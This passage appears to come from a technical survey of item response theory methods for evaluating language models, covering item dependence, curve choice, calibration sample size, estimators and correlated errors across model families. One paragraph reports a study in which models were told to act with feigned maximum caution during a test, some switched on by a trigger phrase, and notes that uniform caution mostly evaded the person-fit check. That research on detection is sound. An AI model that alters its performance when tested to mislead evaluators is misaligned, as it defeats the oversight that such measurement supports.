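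Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained 71% of the variance on average. However, several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They call this weak evidence of specialisation. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which he found a second component, strong coding with weak vision and maths, that he named "Claudiness".

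### Duplicate questions and Yen's Q3

Local independence allows an analyst to multiply the probabilities of separate answers and to add up the information from each item. Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, from 1984, tests this assumption for each pair of items. The analyst first calculates a residual for every answer, which is the score (1 or 0) minus the predicted chance of success. A model with a predicted 80% chance has a residual of 0.2 if it answers correctly and −0.8 if it does not. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all the models. If only ability links the items, Q3 should be about zero. A positive value means that models that do better than predicted on one item tend to do so on the other.

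Li and colleagues calculated Q3 for the five benchmarks in ATLAS, their adaptive test. They adjusted each value by subtracting the average Q3 over all pairs of items.

| Benchmark | 99th percentile of adjusted Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.202 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.144 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.257 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| ARC | 0.208 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
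| WinoGrande | 0.187 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Before any adjustment, the average Q3 was between 0.002 and 0.011. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that local independence holds reasonably well overall, and they attribute the high values for some item pairs to shared templates or topics. The low average is weak evidence, because the scoring equation makes each model's weighted residuals sum to about zero. Positive and negative Q3 values therefore largely cancel out, whether or not the items are locally independent.

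The high Q3 values are more informative. ATLAS calibrated HellaSwag on 3,467 models. If those models were independent respondents, two unrelated items would rarely have a Q3 above 0.05, so chance does not explain the pairs above 0.20. Even if only one per cent of pairs are that high, each item in a bank of 5,600 would have 56 such partners on average. This may especially affect adaptive tests, because they tend to select discriminating items, and items that agree for reasons other than ability can look more discriminating than they are.

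Q3 also detects when a test measures more than one ability. On the evenly mixed test above, M and R each have a θ of 0.80, which predicts that they will solve 69% of the maths questions and 69% of the reading questions. M does better than predicted on maths and worse on reading, and R does the reverse, so the residuals of any two maths questions tend to be positively correlated.

Exact copies are the extreme case of dependence between items. Suppose a test has 12 items, each with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability. The total information is 12 and the standard error is 0.29. If someone adds a copy of every item, the formula gives an information of 24 and a standard error of 0.20, although the copies provide no new evidence. A mistake in one question would also count twice. Real benchmarks contain milder forms of dependence. For example, RM-Bench includes several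 items built from each pair of answers.

Epoch AI's method has the same problem with whole benchmarks. The fit minimises the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, with one term for each model on each benchmark. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty gives it two terms per model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge in effect doubles its weight, although no question or answer has changed. They used whole-benchmark scores because answers to individual questions are often unavailable. Such a split would not affect question-level IRT, but near-identical questions would still count repeatedly.

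### Which curve fits, and is the floor a guess?

The choice of curve determines the predicted chance of success on every unasked item. To compare the versions, analysts often use BIC and a similar score called AIC. With the roughly 170 models in the safety study, the penalty for each extra parameter is about 5 points under BIC and 2 under AIC.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compared the Rasch model with the 2PL on eight benchmarks. The 2PL had the better AIC on all eight, but Rasch had the better BIC on seven. The researchers favor the 2PL because the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and a likelihood-ratio test strongly rejected Rasch's assumption of equal discriminations on every benchmark. That test treats the evaluated models as independent respondents, so it may overstate the evidence against Rasch.

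Adding a floor improved AIC on only one benchmark, HarmBench. HarmBench has no answer options to guess from, and the researchers suggest that a lenient judge sometimes passes a weak model's answer. Adding a ceiling never helped. However, the 4PL contains the 3PL as a special case, so it should never fit worse, yet it did on several benchmarks. The fitting had failed, so these results cannot rule out real ceilings.

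The evidence for a guessing floor is stronger on multiple-choice tests. Li and colleagues compared how well short adaptive tests predicted full scores under the 2PL and the 3PL. The table shows results under their loosest stopping rule, where the two versions needed similar numbers of items on four of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items, 3PL | Error in score, 3PL | Items, 2PL | Error in score, 2PL |
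|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 2.3 points | 30 | 5.2 points |
| HellaSwag | 30 | 2.1 points | 30 | 3.5 points |
| ARC | 30 | 3.4 points | 33 | 7.7 points |
| GSM8K | 31 | 4.2 points | 31 | 4.2 points |
| WinoGrande | 32 | 5.0 points | 51 | 3.6 points |

The floor, c, made no difference on GSM8K, where models write out their answers, but it helped on three multiple-choice tests. On WinoGrande, the 2PL, which has no floor, had the lower error but used 19 more items. A floor should matter most on WinoGrande because each question has only two options. It did not reduce the error there, which suggests that c does more than correct for guessing.

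Li and colleagues also checked the overall fit of their 3PL curves with a statistic called RMSEA. Psychometricians usually consider values below 0.05 good and values up to 0.08 acceptable. ATLAS scored between 0.044 and 0.069, but only on the items left after it had dropped those that nearly every model solved and those that barely correlated with total scores. The metabench items fitted poorly on TruthfulQA, at 0.139. For *tinyBenchmarks*, Li and colleagues report values from 364 to 647, so far outside the usual range that the calculation probably failed.

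Like the classifiers that always predict one class, a language model that cannot answer a question may pick the same option every time, because of the option's position, its wording or a bias from training. Li and colleagues therefore warn against reading c as a guessing rate. If most of the weak models always choose option C on a four-option test, c will be well above 25% on items where the answer is C and close to zero on the rest.

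Truong and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in MMLU. Many models tend to choose "All of the above" when it is available, and it is usually the right answer, so they do unusually well on some of the harder questions. A high floor on such a question would reflect a shortcut the question's author allowed.

### When a model answers the same item twice

Examiners can hardly ask a pupil the same question twice, because the pupil may remember it, but researchers can do this with models. In the safety study, researchers repeatedly collected answers to the same items from the same commercial services. A typical service gave inconsistent results on 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier scores the answers. The figure was 25% on TruthfulQA, where software scores answers by applying a cut-off to their similarity to reference answers.

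If a model had an 80% chance of success on each attempt at an item, two attempts would disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The 2.8% disagreement is possible only if most of the chances of success are close to 0 or 1. On a benchmark like this, the probability on the curve is therefore mainly the share of equally able models that succeed, as in Birnbaum's older definition. Asking a model the same question ten times provides much less information than asking it ten different questions.

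The 25% on TruthfulQA includes scoring errors as well as changes in the answers. If scoring errors alone caused that much disagreement and were equally likely on every item, the scoring software would have to reverse about 15% of results. A model that answered every item correctly would then fail about 15% of them, and one that answered every item incorrectly would pass about 15%. In practice, the reversals probably cluster on answers near the cut-off, so some items are much noisier than others.

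A service can also change without notice. One service's answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those it gave two months earlier, when ordinary variation for that service would have produced a difference on about 2%. An analyst who combined the old and new answers in one row of the response matrix would get an ability estimate that describes neither version of the service.

### Does an item have the same curve for everyone?

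If the IRT model is correct, ability is the only trait of a respondent that affects its chance of solving an item. Calibrating the item on weak models or on strong ones should then give the same curve, apart from the choice of zero and unit for the ability scale. This property, called invariance, lets analysts calibrate items once and use them for models released later.

Psychometricians test whether an item works the same way across groups by looking for differential item functioning, or DIF. An item shows DIF if respondents from two groups have different chances of solving it even though their abilities are equal. For example, a question about sailing terms may be easier for children from the coast than for equally able children from inland. A lower average score in one group does not by itself show DIF, because the groups may differ in ability.

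Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the idea to translation. They tested 102 models on the 250 maths problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. The "groups" here are the same models working in English and in another language.

The DIF test by Dhar and colleagues links the two difficulty scales with anchor items, the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. If the anchors are 0.6 units harder in Swahili than in English, for example, the analyst subtracts 0.6 from every Swahili difficulty. A question with difficulty 0.5 in English and 1.9 in Swahili is still 0.8 units harder in Swahili after this adjustment, and a significance test shows whether estimation error could explain the difference. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes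 from specific items that shift in translation. The method depends on the anchors, because any shift peculiar to them distorts the adjusted difficulty of every other item.

They also used Kendall's W to measure how closely the languages agreed on the order of the items. W is 1 if every language gives the same order, and unrelated orders would give about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven.

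| Item parameter | MGSM, 11 languages | Global MMLU, seven languages (range over subject areas) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (1PL) | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Discrimination (2PL) | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| Guessing parameter (3PL) | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Difficulty carries over moderately well from one language to another, and better between related languages. Its rank correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discrimination barely carries over, and in one subject area the agreement was no better than chance. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves within a language, the estimates agreed strongly, so poor estimation alone does not explain the weak agreement across languages. An evaluator who picks items for their high discrimination in English has little reason to expect the same items to discriminate well in Swahili.

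MGSM has no answer options, so models have almost no chance of guessing correctly. The agreement of 0.41 on the guessing parameter c for MGSM is therefore another sign that c captures something other than guessing. Dhar and colleagues instead interpret the agreement on c as evidence that success by chance persists after translation.

Invariance across kinds of model has had a weaker test. Li and colleagues withheld all 321 models of the Mixtral family, calibrated the ARC items on 3,296 others, then gave the Mixtral models the adaptive test. At the strictest setting, the error in θ was 0.091, against 0.084 for a random split of the models. But this error is the difference between a short-test and a full-test estimate that used the same item parameters, so if some items worked differently for Mixtral, both estimates could be wrong in the same way. The error in the percentage score, which does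 not have this problem, was 4.4 points for Mixtral, against 3.2 for the random split.

The most ambitious use of invariance is to score models with item parameters estimated from people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto score language models with the official 3PL calibration of the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Lalor and colleagues likewise scored a neural network on a scale built from human responses. Both approaches work only if the same questions are hard for people and models.

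Analysts can also check whether a single model follows the calibrated curves. A person-fit statistic is low when a respondent fails easy items and passes hard ones, a pattern examiners use to look for cheating. In the safety study, the researchers instructed models to act with maximum caution during a test, to see whether the statistic would detect the pretence. It flagged 90% of runs when the model was cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% when a trigger phrase switched the caution on. The threshold also flagged 10% of ordinary models. When a model was cautious on every item, the statistic flagged only 35% of runs, because uniform caution looks like ordinary high ability. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model identified 84% of those runs.

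### Difficulty from an item's content

Another approach is to rate items by their content. These ratings stay the same when stronger models appear, and a new question can be rated before any model has answered it.

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the content of each item to determine which skills count on it, but still estimates difficulty from the answers. A language model labelled each question in three maths benchmarks with the skills it requires, from a list of 35 that ranges from algebra to multi-step problem solving. Experts reviewed the whole list and checked a random 10% of the labels. A neural network based on multidimensional IRT then estimated 35 abilities for each of 41 models, along with the items' difficulty and discrimination. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) also combines content with answers, and uses the structure of each item to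 anchor its parameters.

Detailed labels take up experts' time and divide the evidence among many skills, which makes the estimate for each skill less reliable. The weak results in *Beyond Scores* came from skills with fewer than ten questions. For skills with enough questions, the median rank correlation between the ability estimates from two benchmarks was 0.66. This shows that the estimates carry over to new questions, but the skills may still not be distinct, because the same agreement would appear if some models were simply better than others at everything.

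Difficulty ratings can also omit something that makes problems hard for models. A translated MGSM problem requires the same arithmetic as the original, so a rating of the arithmetic would give both the same difficulty. Yet the problems' order of difficulty changed considerably between languages. Raters could add a scale for language, but they would only know they needed one after comparing their ratings with models' answers.

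## How many models does a reliable fit need?

Short tests, fault-finding and ability scores all depend on item parameters estimated from a calibration set, and in machine learning these sets contain few models. A human test typically has thousands of test takers and a few dozen items, whereas benchmarks have far more items than models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 language models and 5,255 items. Zhou and colleagues had 12 models and 41,871 items, which gives about 500,000 answers in total but only 12 per item, and the 4PL has four parameters to estimate for each item.

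Adding items does not solve this. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, simulated answers from known parameters and then estimated those parameters from the answers. More items mainly improved the ability estimates, while more models mainly improved the item parameter estimates. In the simulations of *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Real data show the same asymmetry. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), where language models grade pupils' answers, the estimates of the models' abilities hardly changed from one half of the answers to the other, but the estimates of the answers'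 difficulty varied more from one half of the models to the other.

Applying the information formula to items instead of models gives a best case. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the models' abilities are known exactly and follow a standard normal distribution, and the models err independently.

| Models | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
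|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With 12 models, an item whose true discrimination is 1 could easily be estimated at 0.3 or 1.7. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a common rule that a stable 2PL fit needs at least 200 respondents. Real calibrations need more models than the table suggests, because the abilities are also estimated and near copies of one model add less information than independent models.

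### Estimates that run off to infinity

Some items have no finite estimate of discrimination. Suppose eight strong models have an ability of 0.7, four weak ones have an ability of −1.4, and an item's difficulty is halfway between, at −0.35. All the strong models solve the item and all the weak ones fail. These 12 answers have a probability of 0.25 if the discrimination is 2, 0.60 if it is 3, and 0.9997 if it is 10. A steeper curve always fits better, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The difficulty is also poorly determined, because a nearly vertical curve fits almost equally well anywhere in the gap between the two groups.

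Chance alone often produces such a split in a small set of models. If the item's true discrimination is 2, the 12 models will split perfectly a quarter of the time. With 120 models in the same proportions, the chance of a perfect split is about one in a million.

If every model solves an item, lowering its difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate runs to minus infinity, and it runs to plus infinity if every model fails the item. Researchers usually delete these items. Items that perfectly split the stronger models from the weaker ones are more dangerous because they appear at the top of the list when an analyst sorts items by discrimination.

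Difficulty also becomes unstable when the curve is almost flat. Software often writes the exponent of the 2PL as aθ + β, then calculates the difficulty as b = −β/a. If β is 1, an a of 0.02 gives a difficulty of −50 and an a of 0.01 gives −100. More models do not always fix this. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* used results from 6,544 leaderboard entries for MMLU, and 46 of the 100 questions on abstract algebra still had a discrimination of zero. In high school government and politics, only five of 193 did. The method does not allow negative discriminations, so some of the zeros may be questions on which abler models did worse.

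Having too few models can also ruin the whole fit. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tried to fit the 2PL to 15 models, with a penalty that pulled the discriminations towards 1. The software had not converged after two million evaluations of the formula. The abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, although no discrimination exceeded 1.70. Penalizing only the discriminations doesn't prevent this, because the predicted chances depend only on a(θ − b), so the software can make the curves nearly vertical by stretching the ability scale instead of raising a.

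The 1PL did converge on the same data and kept the models in their original order. The preserved order is a weak check on the fit, because the 1PL always reproduces the accuracy ranking when the data are complete and scored right or wrong.

### Five ways to fit the curves

The alternating procedure that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used on classifiers is a form of joint maximum likelihood, which treats each ability as another unknown to estimate. The textbook chapter *Joint maximum likelihood estimation* traces the problem with this approach to a 1948 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott.

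An extreme case shows how the bias arises. Two language models, A and B, take a long test on which the Rasch model is true. A alone solves 300 questions and B alone solves 150. Questions that both solve or both fail have infinite difficulty estimates and contribute nothing. When exactly one model solves a question, the odds that it is A are exp(θ_A − θ_B). The observed odds are 2, so A's lead is log 2, or 0.69. But the joint method also estimates each question's difficulty from its two answers, and for these 450 questions it places the difficulty halfway between the two abilities. A's predicted chance of solving one of them is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B)/2)). Matching this to A's observed share of two thirds requires a lead of 1.39, twice the correct value.

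With two models, adding questions does not remove the bias, because each new question has a difficulty that must be estimated from only two answers. With N models, the bias in the Rasch model stretches the gaps between ability estimates by a factor of roughly N/(N − 1), which is a 9% stretch for 12 models and 1% for 100. Because the stretch is even, it does not change the ranking. In human testing, where many people answer a few items, the same bias affects the difficulty estimates.

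Joint estimation can also reach the wrong solution because the likelihood may have several peaks. Qu and colleagues developed a fast alternating method and ran it from different starting values on six benchmarks. On five, the ability estimates from different runs had rank correlations of at least 0.99. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, some comparisons had an average correlation of 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.36 over 50 repetitions. An almost complete reversal of the model ranking in two of the 50 repetitions would produce these numbers.

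Marginal maximum likelihood avoids estimating the abilities and the items together. The analyst assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually the standard normal, and the software looks for the item parameters that make the rows of answers most probable on average over that distribution. It starts with provisional curves and calculates how plausible each ability value is for each respondent. It then refits the curves using these plausibilities as weights, and repeats both steps. If the assumed distribution is right, the estimates approach the true parameters as respondents are added, even on a short test, so the method suits an exam with thousands of candidates. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used it too, with some additions to stabilise it.

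Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values of each parameter are plausible before seeing the answers. The software then draws thousands of complete sets of parameters, and sets that fit both the prior and the answers appear more often. The spread of an item's difficulty across the draws measures how uncertain that difficulty is. This takes a lot of computation on a large benchmark. Qu and colleagues' data for MMLU-Pro contain 26.6 million answers, and a 2PL fit to them has about 26,000 parameters, which the software has to redraw for every set.

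Variational inference replaces that long run of draws with an approximation. It gives each parameter a simple distribution, often its own normal curve, and adjusts the curves until together they are as close as possible to the exact answer. This is much faster and can process the data in batches. However, separate curves miss errors that occur together, such as when a set of abilities and a set of difficulties could all be too high at once. *Fitting Bayesian item response theory models using deep learning* compares the method with MCMC in simulations. Both were accurate in low-dimensional settings, but variational inference sometimes understated the uncertainty in larger ones.

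PSN-IRT, Zhou and colleagues' method, is a neural estimator. One network receives a code for the language model and estimates its ability. A second receives a code for the item and estimates its four parameters. The 4PL formula uses these values to calculate the model's chance of answering the item correctly, and training adjusts both networks to bring the predicted chances closer to the recorded answers. The codes are arbitrary labels, so they give the networks no information about a question's wording. When Zhou and colleagues supplied the wording in numerical form, the predictions got worse.

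Researchers compared PSN-IRT with older methods on 12 models. To test reliability, they estimated each model's ability separately from two parts of the test data. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so the number of pairs that changed order between the two estimates can be calculated directly from Kendall's τ.

| Method (all 4PL) | Answers predicted correctly | Kendall's τ | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
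| Maximum likelihood | 72.1% | 0.970 | 1 |
| MCMC | 70.7% | 0.970 | 1 |
| Variational inference | 72.0% | 0.909 | 3 |
| PSN-IRT | 80.0% | 1.000 | 0 |

PSN-IRT's advantage in reliability over maximum likelihood amounts to one pair. It does predict better, but another neural method that gives each item only a difficulty reached 79.7%, so good predictions do not show that the four parameters are right. Zhou and colleagues refitted PSN-IRT to random subsets of the items and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the original item parameters. Every refit used answers from the same 12 models, and a different set of models could have changed the parameters much more.

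PSN-IRT also gives a single value for each model's ability, with no margin of error. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds one by approximating the uncertainty in the last layer of the networks. With these margins included, only a small fraction of model pairs on a 12-model leaderboard had clearly different abilities.

### Where the methods fail

Real data cannot show which method estimates item parameters most accurately, because the true values are unknown. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, therefore used item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks to simulate response matrices under three IRT models. They fitted the models to these matrices with marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a PSN-IRT-type neural estimator. They checked the rankings, predicted performance and item parameters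 across 18,000 simulated conditions.

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods still ran, but they could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. An analyst with a large benchmark and few models may therefore be able to run only the methods that are least reliable with few models.

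Qu and colleagues found that even 2,211 models did not guarantee a fit. They used mirt, a standard package for marginal maximum likelihood, on that many models from a public leaderboard. It worked on the two benchmarks with 541 and 756 items but failed on the four with between 1,192 and 12,032. They attribute the failures to items that nearly every model answers alike and pairs of items with nearly identical answers, both of which become more common as a benchmark grows. In their simulations, py-irt, a popular package for variational inference, always returned estimates, but its item parameters were much less accurate than those from the other methods. They changed only the limit on training rounds from its default settings, so other settings might do better.

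When abilities are clustered, an item's curve is uncertain in the gaps where the calibration set has no models. In the example with eight strong and four weak models, a curve with a discrimination of 15 fits the perfect split almost equally well with a difficulty of −1.0 or 0.3. A new model with an ability of 0 would almost certainly solve the item under the first curve, but would have a 1% chance under the second. A normal prior can make this worse because it assumes most models are near the middle of the scale. Adding a few models of intermediate ability would help more here than adding many at either end.

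### Why the steepest items disappoint

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* has the clearest check on real data. The researchers randomly split their models into two halves, fitted a 2PL to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, averaged over ten such splits.

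Selecting the items with the highest estimates explains much of this loss. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 items, all with a true discrimination of 1, and that estimates from half of the models have a standard error of 0.5. The 25 highest estimates will average about 2.0, purely by chance. In the other half of the models, the same items will average about 1.0, or 50% of the first average. If the true discriminations also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top 25 average about 2.5 in the first half and 1.7 in the second. These items do discriminate better than average, but by only half as much as the first estimates suggested. Infinite estimates make the drop larger, since one such estimate can dominate the first average.

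Overestimating discrimination matters most for short tests, because an item's information depends on the square of its discrimination. If an item's true discrimination is 28% of its estimate, its true information at its own difficulty is only 8% of the estimated information. Software that always chooses the most informative item will tend to choose items whose discrimination is overestimated, and the test will look more precise than it is.

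To address this, the researchers added a normal prior on the intercept β and a log-normal prior on the discriminations, meaning that the logarithm of a follows a normal distribution. These priors make extreme values less probable, so an item needs more evidence to get an extreme estimate. For the item that split 12 models perfectly, a log-normal prior with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 0.5 gives a most probable discrimination of about 1.7 instead of infinity, if the difficulty stays halfway between the groups.

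With priors, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. The researchers report that most of the other estimates hardly changed, and they recommend priors as standard practice for sets of this size.

The higher percentages don't by themselves prove that the estimates are better. A prior strong enough to force every discrimination to the same value would raise the figure to 100% but remove all information about which items are best. The same study provides better evidence: its short tests, which used the regularised estimates, predicted the scores of held-out models more accurately than random items did at short lengths. With only a dozen models, any estimate depends heavily on the prior, so two analysts with different priors can get different item parameters from the same answers.

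### Getting more from a small set

A few models may be enough for a less ambitious fit. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses MCMC to estimate item difficulties from 12 models chosen for their range of ability. The fits passed all seven diagnostic checks on every benchmark, and the researchers conclude that 12 models suffice for stable difficulties. That is plausible for a rough picture of how hard a benchmark is. But in a Rasch model with complete data, an item's difficulty depends only on how many models solved it, so 12 models can produce at most 13 different difficulties, however many items there are. The diagnostics also check only whether the calculation ran properly, and testing whether the difficulties are stable would require repeating the fit with a different set of models.

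Researchers can also collect more information from each model. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out that asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers without adding a respondent. Its method uses the probability a model gives to the correct option where this is available, and right-or-wrong answers elsewhere. In one simulation with 100 right-or-wrong respondents, adding 50 respondents with probabilities improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 right-or-wrong respondents. Adding right-or-wrong respondents to 100 with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier answers equal weight.

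These gains depend on how much the simulated probabilities varied, and the researchers chose that amount rather than measuring it. The two kinds of response also have to reflect the same ability. For 22 models with both kinds of result on MMLU, the average probability of the correct option was lower than the accuracy, so a model's estimated ability tended to be higher from its right-or-wrong answers than from its probabilities.

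Fei and colleagues use a method that takes into account which wrong option each model chose. A right-or-wrong matrix loses this information because it records every wrong answer the same way, whether the model chose a tempting option or an absurd one. They found that their option-level method could calibrate a multiple-choice benchmark with fewer models than the usual versions of IRT.

Mixed models are an alternative to a full IRT calibration. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, recommends a version called generalised linear mixed models. In a simple model of this kind, the log-odds of a right answer are the language model's average level plus a deviation for the question. The deviations come from a normal distribution whose variance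 the software estimates from all the questions together. A question that every language model answers correctly still gets a finite difficulty, because the shared distribution pulls the estimate towards the average. This pull is stronger when few language models have answered the question.

Keller and colleagues use the approach to estimate item difficulties and to divide the variation in results among its sources, which helps an evaluator judge how much a score depends on the choice of questions. This simple version is close to the Rasch model and gives every item the same discrimination. It therefore avoids the parameter that is hardest to estimate from small sets of models, but it cannot show which items separate models most sharply.

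## What happens when the models are variants of one another?

Adding models to a calibration set improves the item parameter estimates only if the new models' responses add information. Many respondents in machine-learning studies are variants of the same model. Public leaderboards contain many modified versions of the same base model, and some researchers produce respondents by retraining one network or saving it at several points in training. Such variants tend to make the same errors, but IRT software treats each one as a separate test taker.

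### Ninety copies and two items

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, write the likelihood as a product over respondents and items. Multiplying over respondents assumes that they are independent, and two copies of a model that always gives the same answers violate that assumption completely. If the first copy fails an item, so does the second, so the probability of seeing both rows of responses is the same as the probability of seeing one. The formula squares that probability instead. With 90 copies, it raises the probability to the 90th power, so fitting that row increases the likelihood far more than fitting any other.

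Suppose ten unrelated models answer two items, and five models pass each item. An analyst then adds 90 copies of a model that passes item 1 and fails item 2.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among 10 unrelated models | 5 | 5 |
| Passes among 90 copies | 90 | 0 |
| Pass rate over all 100 rows | 95% | 5% |
| Log-odds of passing | 2.94 | −2.94 |

The log-odds now differ by about 5.9, although the two items are equally hard for the other ten models. If all the models have about the same ability on the rest of the benchmark, a Rasch fit places the items about 5.9 units apart. It then predicts that the next unrelated model of that ability has a 95% chance of passing item 1 and a 5% chance of passing item 2. Because the software treats the 100 respondents as independent, it reports a standard error of only about 0.65 for the gap, which therefore appears to be nine standard errors wide.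 If the copied model counted only once, the gap would be 0.36, well within its standard error of about 0.86.

Copies can also make a sound question look faulty. Suppose the copied model is stronger than the other ten but fails item 2, and success on that item is unrelated to ability among the ten. The forced-ceiling test of Land and Bikel compares a falling curve with a rising one. With one copy in the matrix, the answers are about twice as probable under the falling curve as under the rising one. With 90 copies, they are about 400,000 times as probable, although the 89 extra copies only repeat the same failure.

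### How much a family is worth

Real variants usually differ on some items, so a set of them provides more information than one model but less than the same number of unrelated models. The design effect measures this loss of information. Survey researchers use it to correct for sampling whole schools or households, whose members resemble one another.

Take a family of m models. After allowing for ability and item difficulty, suppose that each model's error on an item has variance σ² and that any two models' errors correlate at ρ. If the models were independent, their average error would have variance σ²/m. Each pair also contributes a covariance of ρσ², and adding these up gives

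variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of models by it gives the number of independent models that would provide the same information. For 100 models in ten families of ten, the results are as follows.

| Correlation within families | Design effect | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 |
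| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 12 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.5 within families, the 100 models provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found in simulations that the error in item parameters falls with the square root of the number of respondents, so the true standard errors would be about 2.3 times the reported ones. Adding more variants would hardly help, because ten families with this correlation can never provide more information than 20 independent models, however large the families are.

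Families of unequal size are a bigger problem, because an ordinary fit weights every row equally. In the example with 90 copies, one model has 90% of the weight. The 100 rows then estimate an item's pass rate about as precisely as 1.2 independent models would, so the analyst would get a more precise estimate by deleting the copies and keeping the other ten models. The design effect is exact for an average such as a pass rate but only a guide for IRT parameters, because models of different ability contribute different amounts of information.

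### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. With 349 models and 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. With 71 models and 14,042 questions from HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%.

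Some pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. Two Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related text model, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87%, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An analyst who grouped models by company would have treated text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 as independent.

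Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes a pair of models agree. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the baseline agreement for a pair of average accuracy was about 40%. A shared developer was associated with a modest increase of 6.6 percentage points, and a shared architecture with another 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probabilities a model gives to each option.

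These figures cannot simply replace ρ in the design effect, because a right-or-wrong matrix records two wrong answers as two zeros, whichever options the models chose. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so unrelated models will often choose the same one. Still, the figures make it unlikely that 349 leaderboard models are anything like 349 independent test takers.

The way benchmarks score answers can add to the dependence. Kim and colleagues found that a language model judging other models tends to overrate those weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer or family, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In a response matrix scored this way, related models would share the judge's scoring errors as well as their own mistakes.

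*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures how errors correlate within and between models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model, depending on the analysis, and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from two different models. After subtracting a model's mean error on each item, the errors in its repeated answers were practically uncorrelated, at −0.01 to 0.03. Repeated answers from one model are therefore independent given that model's own difficulty with each item. IRT makes the stronger assumption that they are independent given a difficulty shared by all models.

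Errors in the answer key could also make models appear to fail together. The same researchers flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly mislabelled, but removing these changed the shared error by only 5.3%. The remaining possible causes are features of the questions themselves, which are what "difficulty" means in IRT, and similarities in the models' training text.

### How a family comes to look independent

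The natural check is to fit an IRT model and see whether the models' errors still correlate. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that this check can fail when it is most needed. The paper's method uses the same residuals as Yen's Q3, but correlates them between two models across items instead of between two items across models.

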